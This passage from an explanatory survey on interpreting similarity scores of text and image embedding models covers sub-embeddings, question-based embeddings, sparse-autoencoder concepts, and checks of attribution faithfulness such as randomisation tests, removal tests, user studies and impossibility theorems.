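| Who did what to whom | 48.3 | 60.8 |
| Names of people and places | −14.4 | 51.1 |
| Words that refer to the same thing | 23.2 | 43.3 |
| Negation | −2.0 | 33.0 |

A sentence about two cats looking at a window and a sentence about one white cat looking out of a window had a similarity score of at least 0.70, although people had rated the pair 0.52. The quantity sub-embeddings had a cosine of −0.15, which points to the difference between two cats and one. For "The man likes cheese" and its negation, the negation cosine was −0.30, which is in the right direction. But with a correlation of only 33.0, a user should not rely on the negation cosine of a single pair.

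A sub-embedding's contribution to the score depends on its length as well as its cosine, so these cosines are not shares of the score. Suppose both sentences have embeddings of length 1, each with a concept part of length 0.96 and a quantity part of length 0.28. If the cosine is 0.9 for concepts and −0.15 for quantity, the contributions are 0.96² × 0.9 = 0.83 and 0.28² × (−0.15) = −0.01. The disagreement about quantity barely affects the total score of 0.82.

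The residual may matter more than any named aspect. The similarity computed from the residual alone had a rank correlation of 99.3 with S³BERT's full score, compared with 61.9 for negation and 60.1 for quantity. The residual therefore largely determines how a pair ranks, although the named aspects can still be used to identify differences between the two sentences.

### Embeddings made of yes-or-no answers

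Every entry in a question-based embedding is the answer to a question such as "Is the article about sports?", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If one text has four yes answers, another has nine, and they share three, their cosine similarity is 3/√(4 × 9) = 0.5. Each shared yes contributes a third of that score, so the list of questions answered yes for both texts is a complete explanation.

*Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (2024) gets the answers from a language model, with one call per question for every text. In *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024), Sun, Huang and colleagues estimate that answering 10,000 questions about 8.8 million passages this way would cost $244,551, even with a cheap model and 20 questions per prompt. They instead train small classifiers to predict the answers from an ordinary text embedding. The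 classifiers agree with the language model 96% of the time and reduce the cost to about $41.

Sun and colleagues also improve the questions by grouping similar texts and asking a language model for questions whose answer is yes for one group but no for its neighbours. For example, "Does the animal use echolocation?" separates whales and dolphins from other animals better than "Does it live in water?", which is also true of sharks.

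The loss of accuracy is moderate for comparing sentences but severe for search. The table gives average results on standard tests, where higher is better. The best ordinary encoder, as of 2024, differs between tasks:

| Method | Sentence similarity | Search | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary encoder | 85.93 | 62.14 | 43.07 |
| Questions from Sun and colleagues | 77.60 | 30.30 | 35.48 |
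| Earlier style of questions | 65.20 | 17.03 | 29.02 |
| BM25 (shared words) | – | 47.97 | – |

For search, BM25 is more accurate than question-based embeddings and easier to explain. Opitz and colleagues suggest that these embeddings perform worse because it is hard to find a set of questions that works for all texts.

The explanations are also long. Two sentences share 449 yes answers on average, compared with 1,467 for the earlier style of questions. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, shorten the list by arranging the questions in four levels, from general to specific. The score still uses the specific questions, so accuracy stays the same, but the reader sees the more general questions above them. This list is shorter because several specific questions often share one general question. Using the 3,462 third-level questions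 for the score instead of the 13,914 fourth-level ones lowers accuracy only slightly.

Their search example shows how this can lose detail. The query asks what level of blood pressure is too low, and the passage discusses readings of 90/60. Four specific questions, each answered "yes" for both texts, become two general ones: whether the article aims to enhance understanding or skills, and whether it discusses physical or anatomical concepts. Neither mentions blood pressure, and both would fit thousands of other medical passages. The query also got a "no" and the passage a "yes" for mentioning accepted blood pressure thresholds, so their closest shared topic did not count as a match on that question.

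The answers can also be hard to explain. In both systems, a classifier predicts them from an ordinary embedding, so the shared questions fully explain the final score but not why the classifier answered yes. Oda and colleagues also cite a 2026 workshop paper by Shin and Kim that uses sparse autoencoders to align sentence embeddings with human concepts. This approach starts from the embedding rather than from a list of questions.

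### Wrong names and missing concepts

The concepts in a sparse autoencoder have numbers but no names. Roberts and colleagues call concept 1184 "stripes" because the four image patches that activate it most show stripes. The concept might also respond to checks or to any sharp edges, and four patches can't rule that out. The name can be tested by editing the stripes out of the photograph. If the concept's coefficient doesn't change, the name is wrong.

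Labelled attributes have clearer names, but a method that uses them can't find a property that is missing from its list. If a fashion model matched two products by their backgrounds, SANE would still choose one of its 205 attributes. The sparse autoencoder did find such a property. For a striped shirt and a striped blouse, one of the five most important concepts seemed to represent the contrast between a garment and its background. Roberts and colleagues suggest that a developer could remove this concept's contribution to the score or choose training data that weakens the concept.

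A dictionary can also omit something the encoder uses. For a dot product, we can calculate how much of the score is missing. Suppose the dictionary for shirts A and B contains only stripes. It rebuilds (3, 1) as (3, 0) and (2, 2) as (2, 0), which leaves remainders of (0, 1) and (0, 2). Stripes still have an importance of 12. Multiplying each remainder by the other shirt's full embedding gives 2 + 2 = 4, so no named concept accounts for a quarter of the total of 16. Listing this remainder beside the named concepts would stop a reader from assuming that stripes explain the whole score.

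A dictionary can rebuild an embedding with only a small remainder and still use directions that mean nothing to people. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that adding up directions may miss abstract or relational similarities. For example, two photographs might match because each shows a small object on top of a large one, but a dictionary with separate directions for the objects would have no entry for their arrangement.

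## Checking whether an explanation is right

A heat map, a table of pairs and a list of concepts can all look convincing and still be wrong. Several checks can expose such errors, and some need only arithmetic or a few runs of the encoder. It makes sense to start with those and leave tests with people until last.

### Do the attributions add up?

One check is to add up the attributions and compare the total with the quantity the method divides among them, which is not always the score. For integrated Jacobians, this quantity is the double difference with whole baselines, and for concept removal it is twice the dot product. Banzhaf values have no fixed total. A gap counts as a failure only if the method doesn't predict it. If the gap shrinks with more integration steps, it was numerical error; otherwise, it probably comes from constants or baseline terms.

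An explanation can add up to the correct score and still describe the network wrongly. For the two people with hats and glasses, a table with the rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) and one with the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) both add up to the score of 4. But if the network represents hats and glasses separately, as network A did, only the first table describes it correctly.

### Does the explanation change with the partner?

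One check is to keep one photograph, replace its partner and compute the explanation again. In the earlier example, the left patch received all the credit when the partner was (5, 0), and the right patch received it all when the partner was (0, 5). A method fails the check if it produces the same map for both partners, as RAM would because it ignores the partner.

The check should use two partners whose embeddings have a low cosine similarity, because the map should stay the same if the embeddings point in the same direction.

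Another check is to swap the two inputs. A Siamese network gives the same score in either order, so the swap should only transpose the matrix of pair attributions. One-sided maps lack this symmetry because each describes a different image.

Another test is to change only part of one image in the pair, so that we know which regions should match. *Found in Translation* replaces the eyes or half of a face with the same region from another photograph and checks where the similarity map shows a match. It also cites evidence that networks trained on faces respond to the face as a whole. Replacing the eyes may therefore change how the network treats the rest of the face, so a map that changes slightly elsewhere is not necessarily wrong.

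### Does the explanation change with the weights?

An explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network learned. *Deep Integrated Explanations* (2023) describes the usual test, which replaces the weights with random ones layer by layer, starting from the output, and compares each new explanation map with the original. A method fails if its map barely changes. Another version, which takes more computation, trains a second network on shuffled labels. For a Siamese network, that would mean shuffling which training pairs count as matches.

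*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) ran the weight test on methods that explain a prediction by pointing to similar training examples. For some similarity measures, the rankings of examples before and after randomising the weights had a correlation above 0.7 on two datasets, so those measures would have picked much the same examples for an untrained network.

The randomisation test can also pass bad explanations and fail good ones. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) notes that noisy explanations score well because noise changes on every run. Running the method twice on the unchanged network reveals this noise, because the two maps should agree. The paper also shows that randomising the top layers leaves some activation patterns nearly intact, so a noise-free explanation should still partly resemble the original. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating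 Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) adds that a randomised model may still make meaningful predictions.

This last objection is particularly serious for similarity. A random projection roughly preserves dot products, which is why Eberle and colleagues could use one to shorten their embeddings. Two nearly identical photographs may therefore score highly even with a random encoder, and for much the same reasons as with a trained one. If the randomised network still ranks pairs as the trained one did, an unchanged map is weak evidence against the explanation method.

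### Does removing the credited pair change the score as predicted?

If one person keeps only the glasses and the other only the hat, the first table predicts a score of 0 and the second a score of 1. Network A gives 0, which rules out the second table.

For a real encoder, an explanation can be checked by masking one part of each input and computing the double difference, which takes only two extra encoder runs. The explanation fails if, for example, a pair of parts has an attribution of 0.15 but a double difference that is close to zero or negative. Randomly chosen pairs of parts of the same size are a useful control. If their double differences are just as large, the attribution has not identified an unusually important pair.

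Integrated Jacobians and BiLRP do not define attribution by removal, so their scores need not match the double differences exactly, but they should rank the pairs in roughly the same order. A masking method is better tested with other kinds of edits, such as recolouring a dress or changing a word in the caption, because repeating its own masks mostly tests whether it used enough of them.

When an explanation concerns the system's decision to accept or reject a pair, the test should count those decisions. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* masks the most important region in pairs of different people and the least important region in pairs of the same person, then measures the error rates. If hiding a supposedly unimportant region makes the system reject many genuine matches, either the importance map is wrong or the masking itself is causing the errors.

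### Can a person use it to predict the model?

An explanation can pass all these checks and still be useless to its reader. *Why do These Match?* tested usefulness with a guessing game. Each question showed three images, A, B and C, and asked whether the model had scored B or C as the better match for A. The researchers chose images so that the two scores clearly differed.

The study had 59 participants aged 14 to 50 and 50 sets of three images. There were seven conditions, each with its own group of people, and everyone answered ten questions. The heat maps came from RISE. "Likely attribute" means the attribute that the classifier was most confident about, and "SANE attribute" means the one SANE chose to explain the match. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses and the percentage of people who called the explanation helpful:

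| Explanation shown | Fashion: correct | Fashion: helpful | Animals: correct | Animals: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | – | 42.0 | – |
| Random heat maps | 66.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 18.2 |
| Heat maps | 56.7 | 100.0 | 53.8 | 87.5 |
| Likely attribute | 62.5 | 66.7 | 53.1 | 69.2 |
| SANE attribute | 68.9 | 66.7 | 61.3 | 87.5 |
| Random heat maps and SANE attribute | 65.8 | 75.0 | 59.2 | 66.7 |
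| Heat maps and SANE attribute | 70.0 | 55.6 | 52.5 | 62.5 |

On fashion images, heat maps lowered users' accuracy from 66.0% to 56.7%, yet every user called them helpful. The paper suggests that people misread why the model had highlighted a region. On animals, heat maps raised accuracy from 42.0% to 53.8%, but this was only 3.8 points better than random heat maps, which gave 50%, the same as guessing.

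These figures come from very few answers. Each question received between one and four responses per condition. If all 59 people answered ten questions each, there were 590 answers, or about 42 for each accuracy figure in the table. The difference between two such figures has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is more than the drop on fashion images and about the same as the rise on animals. Each condition also had only about eight people, so "every user" means about eight users. The study is good evidence that people can like an explanation that doesn't help them, but it is too small to rank the seven conditions reliably.

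Later work has added less than one might hope. *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners* (Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2022) explains a pair of sentences by showing other pairs that the model places about equally far apart and that differ in a similar way. In one example, two sentences describe foreign logging and fishing companies, but only one mentions a "dolphin scheme", and their distance is 0.19. The analogy is a pair about Singapore's trade. Only one sentence adds that Singapore is a small city-state, and the distance is 0.21. A reader might conclude that a little extra context adds about 0.2 to the distance, and could test that on a third pair.

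Ramamurthy and colleagues report that their explanations did better than earlier kinds in a user study and in quantitative tests. But individual analogies can be loose. The distance between a man playing a harp and a man playing a keyboard was 0.38, yet one of the top three analogies for that pair, "Women are running" with "Two women are running", had only half that distance.

The ecologists preferred PAIR-X, but the fashion result shows that people's opinions of an explanation are a weak guide to their understanding. For image-text models, Baniecki and colleagues cite user studies by Liang and colleagues as evidence that people need to see interactions between pairs, but they leave the usability of their own method to future work. Roberts and colleagues also call for more user studies, particularly for similarity. A larger version of the guessing game, with pair attributions as one of the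 conditions, would be very useful.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that attributions can be mathematically guaranteed to be complete and still give no useful information about the model's behaviour. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Linear means that if one model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, have both properties.

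The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, a condition neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, someone who sees only the attributions may do no better than random guessing when inferring how the model would respond to a change in a feature.

Suppose, for example, that two models take a single feature, whose baseline is 0 and whose input value is 1. Both models output the feature's value up to 1. Above 1, model F's output keeps rising at the same rate, while model G's falls at that rate. Both models output 1 for this input and 0 for the baseline, so a complete method must give the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But raising the feature to 1.5 changes the output to 1.5 in model F and 0.5 in model G, so the attribution can't be used to predict whether the output will rise or fall.

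This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that every attribution for every network is uninformative. It doesn't apply to linear models, where the attribution determines the slope, or to questions about very small changes, which the plain gradient answers.

The theorem applies directly to one-sided attribution, because fixing the partner makes the score an ordinary function of one input. The row totals in a table of integrated Jacobians have the same limitation, because each total is the integrated gradients attribution of that row's feature for the score with the partner minus the score with the partner's baseline.

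The same example also works for individual cells, which the theorem does not cover. With either F or G as the encoder and both inputs equal to 1, the score and the only cell are both 1. If both inputs rise to 1.5, the score becomes 2.25 with F and 0.25 with G.

The theorem as worded doesn't cover BiLRP, because BiLRP's attributions depend on how the network is built, not only on the function it computes. It doesn't cover the Banzhaf version of FIxLIP either, because that version isn't complete. These exceptions don't guarantee that either method is faithful. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For example, one can learn what happens at 1.5 by running the model at 1.5. The removal check applies the same approach to a pair of parts.

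Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when features are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together. The order of two such features is effectively random. Neighbouring patches of a photograph are often strongly correlated, so I wouldn't read much into which of two adjacent patches ranks higher. Caraker and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models, but the result explains the ensemble rather than the one network that produced the score.

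An attribution that is faithful to the network can still mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews evidence that LRP, SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all assign importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the right answer but help a model cancel noise in other features. Suppose a face patch has the value 5, of which 3 comes from the person and 2 from the lighting, while the background has the value 2 from the lighting alone. An encoder that subtracts the background from the patch gets 3. If the other image's embedding is 1, the patch receives an attribution of 5 and the background −2. The background receives this attribution because the network uses it, even though it contains no information about who the person is.

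### When methods disagree

Opitz and colleagues accept that no method is guaranteed to be faithful, and cite Bilodeau and colleagues on the limits of attribution. They argue that each method can still provide separate evidence about the model, so there is no need to pick one as the right explanation. Their example is the evidence on how text encoders handle negation.

I find this convincing for negation because part of the evidence comes from ranking tests, which don't involve attribution. Agreement between methods is less convincing when they share a weakness. For example, two masking methods that fill regions with black can make the same mistake, as can two methods that enlarge the same last-layer grid.

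Comparisons on the same pairs have shown large disagreements between methods, and the choice of test can reverse their ranking. In the CLIP experiments of Baniecki and colleagues, integrated Jacobians beat FIxLIP in the pointing test with four objects but did worse on insertion and deletion.

Zhang and Günther found a reason to expect Grad-CAM and pixel-level methods to highlight different parts of a face. They used FAME to change a photograph until the network's output at one position of its last 7 × 7 grid approached zero, then looked at which pixels had changed. In the shallowest of three face networks, each position depended mainly on a fixed local area. In the two deeper networks, positions at the top of the grid depended on the centre of the face. For those positions, Grad-CAM would highlight the top of the photograph instead. The published example is a single profile photograph, and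 the test assumes that FAME is correct, but masking the centre of the face could confirm the result.

Explanations can also differ because the networks differ. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compared explanations of models that judge how authentic an image looks. Grad-CAM maps agreed much more closely between networks of the same architecture than between networks of different architectures, where the correlations were only moderate. These models take single images, but pair attributions also differed between the sentence encoders that Möller and colleagues studied. A comparison of explanation methods should therefore keep the network fixed.

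When two methods disagree about one network, the first step is to check whether they measure the same thing. For the cosine of 0.96, the gradient, masking and the dot product gave three different answers, all correct. If both methods are meant to measure the same quantity, the next step is to remove the pair of parts on which they differ most and measure how the score changes. In the hats and glasses example, this measurement was enough to reject a table that had passed every check on its totals.
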